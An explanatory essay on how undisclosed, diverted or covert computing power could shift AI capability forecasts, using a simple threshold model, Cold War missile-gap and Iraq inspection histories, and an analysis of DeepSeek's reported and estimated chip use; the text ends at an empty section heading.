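# Secret computing power and the uncertainty of AI timelines

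## How computing power enters AI forecasts, and what can be hidden

Modern AI models acquire their abilities in training, a computation that occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The computing power used to develop and run AI, called compute, has been one of the better guides to what the resulting models can do. People who forecast when AI will reach a dangerous capability, such as automating AI research or breaking into well-defended networks, therefore start by estimating how much compute the leading developers have and how fast it is growing.

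Those estimates are rough, partly because some people want to hide how much computing power they have. Companies publish little about their chips, smugglers carry some chips past export controls, and a government could run a project that it hides from its rivals. If the true figures are higher than the estimates, the forecast dates are too late. A simple model gives an idea of the size of this error.

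### What a training run is and how to measure one

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, chips process a vast body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting what comes next. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. These two stages make up the training run. It excludes the experiments that researchers do beforehand and inference, which is the use of the finished model.

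The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. An outsider can estimate this by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice (their utilization) and the length of the run in seconds. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second. In an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, 1,000 H100s running for two months at 30 percent utilization perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 5.2 million operations, or about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is the same order of magnitude as the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took far more, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, the figure in Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a run of that size would take 160,000 H100s three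 months.

Few developers use only H100s, so Dean converts mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing their total processing performance by that of one H100. This unit works best for training. For running large numbers of AI research agents, Dean uses memory bandwidth instead, because it limits inference more than processing performance does.

Someone who knows how many chips a training run used still does not know its total computation, since the chips could have worked on it for one month or six. Frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep them under about nine months, which would limit this uncertainty.

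### Why capability has followed compute

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. That is roughly a 10,000-fold increase over the whole period, and the models improved throughout.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a rare look at this connection from inside a company. It reports OpenAI's models' scores on log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. This is about as concrete a description of a capability threshold as anyone has offered, but the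 scores were matched to known capabilities after the fact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores.

AI also improves because developers find better methods and data, so a given capability takes less compute each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and account for it using effective compute, which is the compute a developer has multiplied by the efficiency gained since some starting date. If methods have become ten times more efficient since then, a training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26 FLOP.

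The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Secrecy about compute adds to the uncertainty, because outsiders often do not know how much compute was used to train the models they compare. Controlled tests give lower numbers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model design a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is less than a doubling each year, though the test covered only pretraining, at a tiny fraction of frontier scale.

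Pretraining also doesn't account for all progress in AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss. Yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz likewise reads OpenAI's record as showing that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it omits reinforcement learning.

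Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This break in the trend is a reason for caution about any model with steady growth rates, including the one below.

### The threshold model and the date shift

Let C be the compute that forecasters think the leading developer can put into a training run today, and suppose it grows g-fold a year. After t years it is C × g^t. Let T be the compute that some capability, say automating AI research, would require with today's methods. If methods stood still, the capability would arrive when C × g^t reaches T, which happens after

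t = ln(T/C) / ln g years.

If better methods also cut the requirement a-fold each year, the waiting time falls to ln(T/C) / ln(g × a). Nobody knows T, so forecasters give it a probability distribution, which the formula converts into a timeline forecast. If only compute grows, at fivefold a year, a 100-fold uncertainty in T means 2.9 years of uncertainty in the timeline.

Now suppose the leader really has k times the compute that forecasters assumed. Put k × C in place of C, subtract, and the date moves forward by

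ln k / ln g years.

The shift does not depend on T, so it is the same whether the capability is two years away or twenty, and it grows only with the logarithm of k. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. With g = 4.5, a leader with three times the assumed compute is ahead of the forecast by ln 3 / ln 4.5 = 0.73 years, or about nine months. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 5, the lead is just over eight months.

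Spending data suggest a similar rate. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Each dollar spent on chips also buys about 49 percent more performance every year, so the companies' compute is growing roughly 4.5- to 6-fold a year.

This formula leaves out a, which may be a mistake. If methods improve at the same rate however much compute a developer has, a belongs in the denominator and the shift is only ln k / ln(g × a). But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. The larger was the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer that today's language models use. A developer with more compute would then get more out of the same methods, and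 if the efficiency gain rises as a power of compute, a cancels out and the shift is ln k / ln g. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the conclusion is extrapolated to 10^23. The true shift probably lies between the two values, so ln k / ln g is a sensible upper bound.

| Growth assumed | k = 1.5 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5× a year, gains from methods tied to scale | 3 months | 8 months | 17 months |
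| Compute 5× a year, methods 3× a year with the calendar | 2 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| Compute 5× a year, methods 10× a year with the calendar | 1 month | 3 months | 7 months |
| Compute 2.5× a year, gains from methods tied to scale | 5 months | 14 months | 30 months |

The last row is there because fivefold growth may not continue. The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, also from Epoch AI, finds that they still have plenty of room to increase their share, but expects their growth to depend more closely on chip production within a few years. When growth slows, the known leader needs longer to catch up with a hidden stock of a given size.

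This calculation assumes that one developer holds all the extra compute, uses it in a single run, and is as skilled as the known leader. It also assumes that the multiple k stays constant, so the hidden stock must grow as fast as the visible one. The result depends, too, on how the forecaster estimated T. A forecaster who extrapolates from existing models, and has also underestimated their compute threefold, will set T three times too low. The two errors then cancel, and the date does not move. The date comes earlier only if the hidden compute has not yet been used in any model the forecaster has seen.

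Even where every condition holds, a threefold error is worth months, while published forecasts differ from one another by years.

### Three kinds of hidden compute

It helps to sort hidden compute by who is in the dark about it.

AI developers can lawfully keep their computing power secret, and the public doesn't know how much most frontier developers have. OpenAI is the only one that has directly disclosed its capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates the others' capacity from financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own data center research. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI first, with 1.74 million H100 equivalents, and Google DeepMind second, with 1.58 million. But the 90 percent interval for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. If DeepMind had 2.5 million, it would lead with about 1.5 times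 OpenAI's estimated compute, and the forecast date would move by at most three months.

Diverted chips are those that reached a user in breach of export controls or an agreement. The government unaware of them is usually the one whose rules the buyer evaded. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that smuggling tends to leave no formal records, so the financial and supply-chain data officials normally use to trace chips may not reveal them.

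A covert project is a whole development effort that a state or company hides from those entitled to know of it, typically a treaty partner. According to Barnett, a state could supply one with chips by stockpiling them before an agreement takes effect, or by keeping them in military data centers that it refuses to open to inspectors. Closed military sites are also a problem for honest states, which have to convince a rival that no covert project is running there.

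These kinds of hidden compute overlap, since a covert project may well run on diverted chips, but they enter the formula differently. Undisclosed compute mostly belongs to companies already at the front, so it raises k directly. Diverted chips tend to go to developers who are behind. Unless the chips put their new owner ahead of the leader, they change only the date when the owner's country reaches the capability, not the date when it first appears anywhere. A covert project matters most when an agreement is limiting everyone else, because a modest stock of chips can then be the largest in use.

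### Research compute and takeoff

Most compute goes to uses other than the final training run, though the model has so far assumed that all of it went there. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments in 2024, and in 2025 roughly half of the company's total compute went to serving users. Dean forecasts that a leading company in 2027 will use 35 percent of its compute for research experiments, 20 percent for generating synthetic training data and about 20 percent for training runs.

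A developer can therefore make its final run several times larger by moving chips from other work, without acquiring any more. An outsider who knew the company's total stock exactly would still miss this. Hidden compute can also go entirely into experiments, in which case the final run looks ordinary in size and the advantage appears as better methods. The shift could then exceed ln k / ln g, because the hidden developer would no longer be using the same methods as everyone else. A check on final runs alone would also miss much of what compute is used for.

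The threshold model predicts only when a capability will first appear. If that capability is automating AI research, the important question afterwards is how fast AI improves itself during the period known as takeoff. Whether this feedback accelerates or dies out depends on how much software progress each addition of research effort yields, and Epoch AI's review finds some estimates high enough for acceleration and others too low. A shortage of compute would slow research throughout takeoff, rather than delay one event by a fixed number of months. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a small hidden cluster that could never have trained such a model could still run a copy of one to do research.

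### How fast a secret effort could grow

A developer with enough money can get a small amount of compute quickly, but a large amount takes longer. Epoch AI estimates that renting less than $30 million worth of chips takes almost no time, and buying between $30 million and $1 billion worth takes about half a year. At around $3 billion, the developer needs a new data center, which takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, it needs a very large data center with its own power plant, which takes two to three years. A new cutting-edge chip factory takes four or five years. Overall, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

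Building records since then fit these figures. Epoch AI currently estimates that a data center drawing a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes 2.1 years to build, and *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years across the sites the group has tracked. Smaller projects can be much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. But xAI was not trying to hide the project, and a secret builder has to obtain the same chips, cooling equipment and power supply without attracting notice. New chips are especially hard to get quietly because a few factories make nearly all of the advanced ones. Barnett considers it much easier to track new production than to find chips already sold.

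A secret effort is therefore likely to start with whatever chips it can gather and grow slowly, which undercuts the assumption that k stays constant. If a hidden stock were three times the size of the known leader's and could not grow, a leader whose compute grew fivefold a year would match it in about eight months, the same period that the formula gave as the head start.

An agreement that freezes the leader changes this, because the hidden stock then keeps its rank while better methods make it more useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold efficiency gain per year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. Estimates for catching up with an existing capability are much higher, up to 60-fold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis by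 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two years at that rate would reduce the chips needed from 10,000 to about three. Such a pace seems very unlikely to last, especially under an agreement that also restricted research, but even the threefold rate means that inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters every year.

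## The missile gap and Iraq: how inspection changed forecasts of secret weapons programs

Past estimates of secret weapons programs have been both too high and too low. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast a large force of Soviet missiles that the Soviet Union did not build. In the 1980s, international inspectors visited Iraq twice a year and missed a program to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. In both cases, estimates improved once somebody could look in the right places, so the two histories give some idea of how checks on computing power could improve AI forecasts.

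### Forecasting Soviet missiles without data

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a nuclear warhead from Soviet territory to the United States. Until early 1957, American agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. Garthoff considers that forecast fairly accurate in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. But the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In response, the agencies moved their expected date earlier. Their joint estimate that December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), predicted up to ten missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first ten. Politicians soon began to speak of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor.

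In an August 1958 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, now available from the State Department, the agencies acknowledged that they had good evidence of missile tests but almost none of production or launch sites. According to a footnote, the figures of 100 and 500 were arbitrary and indicated what Soviet industry could manage rather than what Soviet leaders planned.

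Analysts had a firmer basis for forecasting Soviet bombers than missiles, because they knew roughly how many bombers existed and could project from that number. For missiles, the CIA (1961) later explained, they had to rely on indirect evidence and their reading of Soviet military thinking. In February 1960 they worked out how many ICBMs it would take to cripple the American bomber bases, then asked whether Soviet leaders would think such a force worth the cost. Most agencies thought the Soviets wanted a strong deterrent and forecast 350 to 450 launchers by mid-1963. Air Force intelligence thought they wanted decisive superiority and forecast 640, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The Air Force also had a budget to defend, and Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA histories, point out that the largest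 exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from them. Garthoff puts more weight on a general habit of treating the worst case as the prudent estimate.

There were reasons for doubt even then. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to complete 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959. The Soviets had completed only 25, so the panel concluded that they were not running a crash program. The following spring, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed as many as 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find any sign of them.

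Army intelligence argued that other agencies were overestimating because they had set this negative evidence aside. But American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the Air Force could reply that the missiles were somewhere else. Because the agencies could not agree, their August 1960 estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, gave three projections for mid-1963. The Army and Navy favored 200 launchers, the head of the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700.

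### What the satellites settled

That same month, the first successful mission of Corona, a secret American reconnaissance satellite, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the Soviet claim to a large ICBM force was a bluff. By September the agencies had identified three launch complexes, all still under construction. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), now published by the State Department, cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, when the true number was four.

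The table shows how the forecasts changed. The CIA's figure of 150 comes from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memo to one of its senior officials. The final counts come from Bird and Bird.

| Date of forecast | CIA or majority, mid-1961 | Air Force, mid-1961 | CIA or majority, mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
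| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (current) | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The spread between the agencies' forecasts was a poor guide to how wrong they might all be. In August 1960 the highest forecast for mid-1963 was 3.5 times the lowest, and the true figure turned out to be less than half the lowest. By September 1961 all the forecasts had come down, and the majority's range included the true figure. But the agencies disagreed almost as much as before, with the Air Force still dissenting and the highest forecast 3.3 times the lowest.

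The agencies managed this with good coverage of only a little more than half the areas where ICBMs were likely. Partial coverage could set an upper limit on the Soviet force long before it could rule out another site, because a large force would be spread over many sites. At eight launchers per complex, the typical number in the newer design, 200 launchers would need 25 complexes. If these were spread evenly and the photographs covered half the ground, analysts would expect to see about a dozen, and the chance of missing all 25 would be one in 2^25, or about one in 33 million. A single complex would have an even chance of being missed. Two of the five confirmed or possible complexes in the September estimate were in places nobody had previously suspected.

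Construction times also helped the agencies make forecasts. A complex took about two years to build, or perhaps 18 months with practice, so nearly every complex that could be ready by mid-1963 had to be under construction by the end of 1961. The agencies declined to give any figure beyond mid-1963.

When the agencies did forecast further ahead, they made the opposite mistake and estimated too low. In 1964 they expected the Soviets to have 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970, but the Soviets had 1,371. According to Garthoff, the agencies were by then accurate about current and near-term numbers, but assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with a modest deterrent. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* likewise attributes the error to underestimating how much those leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments. Photographs of what the Soviets were building could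 not show what they would decide to build five years later.

The missile gap also shows that secrecy can make a forecast date too early as well as too late. In December 1957 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 100 ICBMs by mid-1960 at the latest, but they still had only 91 in mid-1963. This three-year error is much larger than the months that the threshold model gives for a threefold error in compute. One reason is that the agencies' February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, rather than three times. Another is that the program did not grow steadily. The first Soviet ICBM was enormous and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, so Soviet leaders deployed a handful and waited for a better design. An AI developer could similarly leave a large stock of chips out of its next training run while it waited for better methods or hardware.

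### Iraq: inspectors who saw only declared sites

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations. Iraq had been a party since 1969. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center twice a year to check two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). According to an account published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, escorts took the inspectors to only two or three facilities, and high earth banks hid much of the rest.

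After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. During the second inspection, the Iraqis removed equipment that the chief inspector had ordered them to leave in place. The IAEA reported that photographs of the equipment helped the team conclude that Iraq had been pursuing an undeclared uranium enrichment program. The program used electromagnetic isotope separation, in which magnets bend the paths of lighter and heavier uranium atoms by different amounts so that operators can collect the lighter ones needed for a bomb.

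Even with these powers, inspectors did not learn everything quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq disclosed much more about a separate effort to enrich uranium with centrifuges only after Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left the country in August 1995. Kamel, like Penkovskiy, was well placed, and his departure mattered a great deal.

A short calculation shows why the earlier inspections were worth so little as evidence about hidden sites. Suppose an observer believes with probability p that a secret program exists, and that inspectors would find it with probability d if it did. If they find nothing, the observer's probability should become

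p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p].

Before 1991, d was close to zero for a program outside the declared buildings. With d that low, the formula gives approximately p, so a clean report should not have changed anyone's mind about undeclared sites.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded by trying to raise d. According to the Washington Institute, its reform program had two parts. The first required countries to report a new nuclear installation 180 days before starting construction, instead of 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The second became the Additional Protocol, which deals mainly with undeclared activities. The agency's board approved it in 1997. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, presents the protocol as a response to both Iraq and a hidden plant in North Korea.

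In addition to its nuclear material, a country that accepts the protocol must declare every building on its nuclear sites, its research on the fuel cycle and its manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples to test for traces of enriched uranium. They can compare the declarations with one another and with outside information. An unexplained purchase or a building missing from a site plan gives them a reason to visit. But the protocol is voluntary, and inspectors still need some idea of where to look.

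### Why finding nothing did not persuade in 2003

By December 1998 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of weapons material, and no key nuclear disarmament issues remained, according to a document published by the Acronym Institute. Inspectors then left Iraq for almost four years. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, and inspectors returned the next month.

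On January 27, 2003, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had so far found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. In his memoir, *The Age of Deception*, he recalls that Western officials and commentators attacked the statement and treated circumstantial possibilities as proof. He concedes that the agency could not yet clear Iraq. The IAEA's Baute confirms in *Cronología del Iraq* that inspectors had still found no such evidence by March, when the United States and its allies invaded. After the war, an American-led search team concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

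Some of the disbelief was reasonable given the evidence. An official who thought it 80 percent likely that Iraq had a program should have lowered that estimate to 67 percent when inspectors found nothing, if they had a 50 percent chance of finding an existing program, or to 29 percent if they had a 90 percent chance. But an official who started at 95 percent would still have been at 66 percent even with the 90 percent chance of detection. Iraq had hidden an entire program in the 1980s and parts of it until 1995, which gave skeptics grounds both for thinking a program likely and for doubting that inspectors would find it.

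A skeptic can keep lowering d by treating each failure to find something as evidence of better concealment, much as the Air Force could suppose that Soviet missiles were in places the U-2 had not photographed. The inspectors had no agreed figure for their detection probability to offer in response, and it is unclear whether one would have changed the outcome. ElBaradei recalls an Iraqi official telling him that war was coming whatever Iraq did.

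### How far the comparison holds for AI

Like a missile complex, a large AI training cluster is a physical installation with a concentrated supply chain, which Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers promising for monitoring. It also takes long enough to build that satellite images can give warning, as Corona's photographs did.

The similarity weakens once the building is finished. An ICBM launcher has one purpose. Centrifuges can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, but ordinary companies have no use for thousands of them, while many do buy thousands of AI chips. The same data center can train a frontier model, serve paying customers and work for an intelligence agency, and it may look much the same from above in each case. Corona also needed no Soviet cooperation. To find out whether a training run exceeded a limit, Daley explains, inspectors might need records of how the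 chips are connected and used, which could expose commercial and military secrets. Even an owner who obeys the limit therefore has a legitimate reason to restrict access, and doing so leaves the other side suspicious.

Counting is also less informative for chips than for missiles. Four launchers posed about the same threat in 1962 as in 1961, but the same number of chips can do more as methods improve, so a limit on chips becomes less restrictive over time. Those methods can spread through papers, code and people changing jobs, with no construction site to photograph. Inspectors could destroy Iraq's enrichment equipment, but a model may already have been copied by the time they discover the training run. Daley points out that detection at that stage comes too late to serve as a warning.

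Even with better instruments, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed such inspections. An agreement on AI would face similar bargaining over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly. Daley suggests testing detection methods jointly before negotiating positions become fixed, which would at least give both sides a measured value of d to debate.

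Forecasters can limit the error in their dates by knowing the maximum size of any secret cluster, even without proof that none exists. If checks could rule out any hidden stock more than twice the size of the leader's, the shift in the forecast date under the threshold model would be at most about five months at fivefold annual growth. Corona provided a similar limit on Soviet missiles while half the likely territory was still poorly covered.

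## DeepSeek: better methods or undisclosed chips?

In January 2025, people in the AI industry began arguing about how many chips DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, really had. A month earlier, DeepSeek had published a language model called V3, which cost less than $6 million to train. On January 20 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia then lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some people concluded that advanced AI no longer needed so many chips. Others suspected that DeepSeek had far more chips than it admitted.

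### The $5.6 million training run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training run. DeepSeek priced these at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same processing speed but slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, on a cluster of 2,048 chips running for just under two months.

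Outsiders can check whether this is plausible. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

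Spread over the reported hours, that is 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, or 34 percent of an H800's top speed. This utilization is ordinary, so the reported chips could have done the job. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to reach similar figures of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's total is also not unusual among open models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 6 million H200 hours for Apertus, which has 70 billion weights and uses all of them for every token.

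DeepSeek also released V3's weights, so anyone can confirm the model's size. To hide a final training run ten times larger than it reported, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on about 148 trillion tokens while reporting 14.8 trillion.

DeepSeek stated plainly that its $5.576 million figure for V3 left out earlier research and the trial runs it used to test designs, methods and data. The figure also left out salaries, and it priced the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour. In January 2025, people mistook it for the cost of developing V3.

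### The chips outside the final run

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total chip supply is from *DeepSeek Debates*, a report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. It put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it, and the two companies also used them for trading and serving customers.

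The $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the reported cost of V3, is the price of buying the whole stock of chips, while the V3 figure is two months' rent on a small part of it. In CSIS's summary of the claim, 30,000 of the 50,000 chips were H20s, which have roughly 15 percent of an H100's processing speed, and the other 20,000 were split evenly between H100s and H800s. Altogether that comes to only about 25,000 H100e, or 12 times the cluster that trained V3. A gap of this kind is normal, because little of an AI company's compute goes to final training runs.

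SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, as CSIS points out, and some parts of its estimate are easier to believe than others. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips by mid-2022, before the United States restricted their export. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. The alleged 10,000 H100s are more doubtful. Nvidia was never allowed to sell H100s to Chinese companies, so DeepSeek would have had a good reason to conceal them.

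DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on H800s is nevertheless credible. Many of V3's methods reduce the need for fast connections between chips, and slow connections are the H800's main weakness. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Department from John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee. The letter cited records of Nvidia helping DeepSeek fit its methods to the H800. Moolenaar was complaining about Nvidia, but the records also support DeepSeek's account of its hardware.

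### How hidden compute gets counted as better methods

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by finding an older and a newer model of equal capability and dividing the older model's compute by the newer model's. If the newer model took more compute than they know about, the result is too high.

Suppose last year's best model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and this year another company matches it with a reported 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Based on the reported figure, training methods became ten times more efficient in a year. If the company actually used 10^25 FLOP, the methods became only about three times more efficient, and the rest of the apparent gain came from hidden compute.

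Suppose a forecaster combines this gain with the fivefold annual growth in compute at the leading companies. The table shows the resulting wait for two capabilities, one that would need 100 times the leader's current compute with today's methods and another that would need 10,000 times.

| | Forecaster believes 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Company really used 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from methods | 10-fold | 3-fold |
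| Yearly growth in effective compute | 50-fold | 15-fold |
| Wait if the capability needs 100× | 14 months | 20 months |
| Wait if the capability needs 10,000× | 28 months | 41 months |

Here hidden compute makes the forecast too early, the opposite of its effect in the threshold model. The error grows the further away the capability is, because the forecaster has the wrong growth rate. It disappears if both companies hid compute in the same proportion, since the ratio between the two models' compute is then correct. A forecaster who extends the overall trend in capability, without dividing it into compute and methods, also avoids the error, at least until one of the two slows down.

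Copying can create the same false impression. Patel and colleagues believe that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. A trailing company can save compute by training on a better model's answers. The leader has no better model to learn from, so forecasters shouldn't assume it can make the same saving.

The two explanations have different implications for policy and timelines. If better methods explain DeepSeek's results, export controls on chips gain less time than their designers hoped, and any legal limit on training FLOP needs frequent revision. American companies can also use the same methods on much larger clusters, which brings the first dangerous capabilities closer. If hidden chips explain the results, chips are getting past the controls, which better enforcement might prevent, and the leading companies are no closer to those capabilities than before.

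V3 did not require an unusually large improvement in methods. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls four- to tenfold a year. They also report that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable model from mid-2024, cost tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $20 million, then at those rates a company could match it six months later for $6 million to $10 million. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is slightly below that range. CSIS also considers V3's efficiency consistent with existing trends, and finds it more surprising that the advance came from China. American researchers have since confirmed that the methods work by reproducing some of the results.

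### DeepSeek's newer models

DeepSeek still publishes the size of its models and the amount of text it trains them on. The same formula therefore works for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes two models, and for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Released | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
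| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

V4-Flash took less pretraining compute than V3, yet in DeepSeek's tests its base model beat the base model of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks. Five months later, V4.1-Flash roughly matched the much larger V4-Pro before post-training, with less than half the compute. At that pace, compute efficiency would improve sevenfold in a year.

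This comparison is better than most because both models come from the same company and have public weights. But DeepSeek chose the tests and reported the token counts. It also credits part of the improvement to better training data, and the estimate leaves out any compute DeepSeek spent producing or filtering that data. The true yearly gain could therefore be well below seven.

The largest run in the table came 16 months after V3's and is only three times its size. DeepSeek's runs therefore grew about 2.3-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier models generally. If DeepSeek has a large hidden stock of chips, it hasn't used them to grow its pretraining runs as fast as the frontier.

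DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind the best models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the overall gap at about eight months in May 2026. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, so its figure is probably more reliable. CAISI still called V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. On five of seven benchmarks, V4-Pro was also cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability.

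### The evidence for restricted chips

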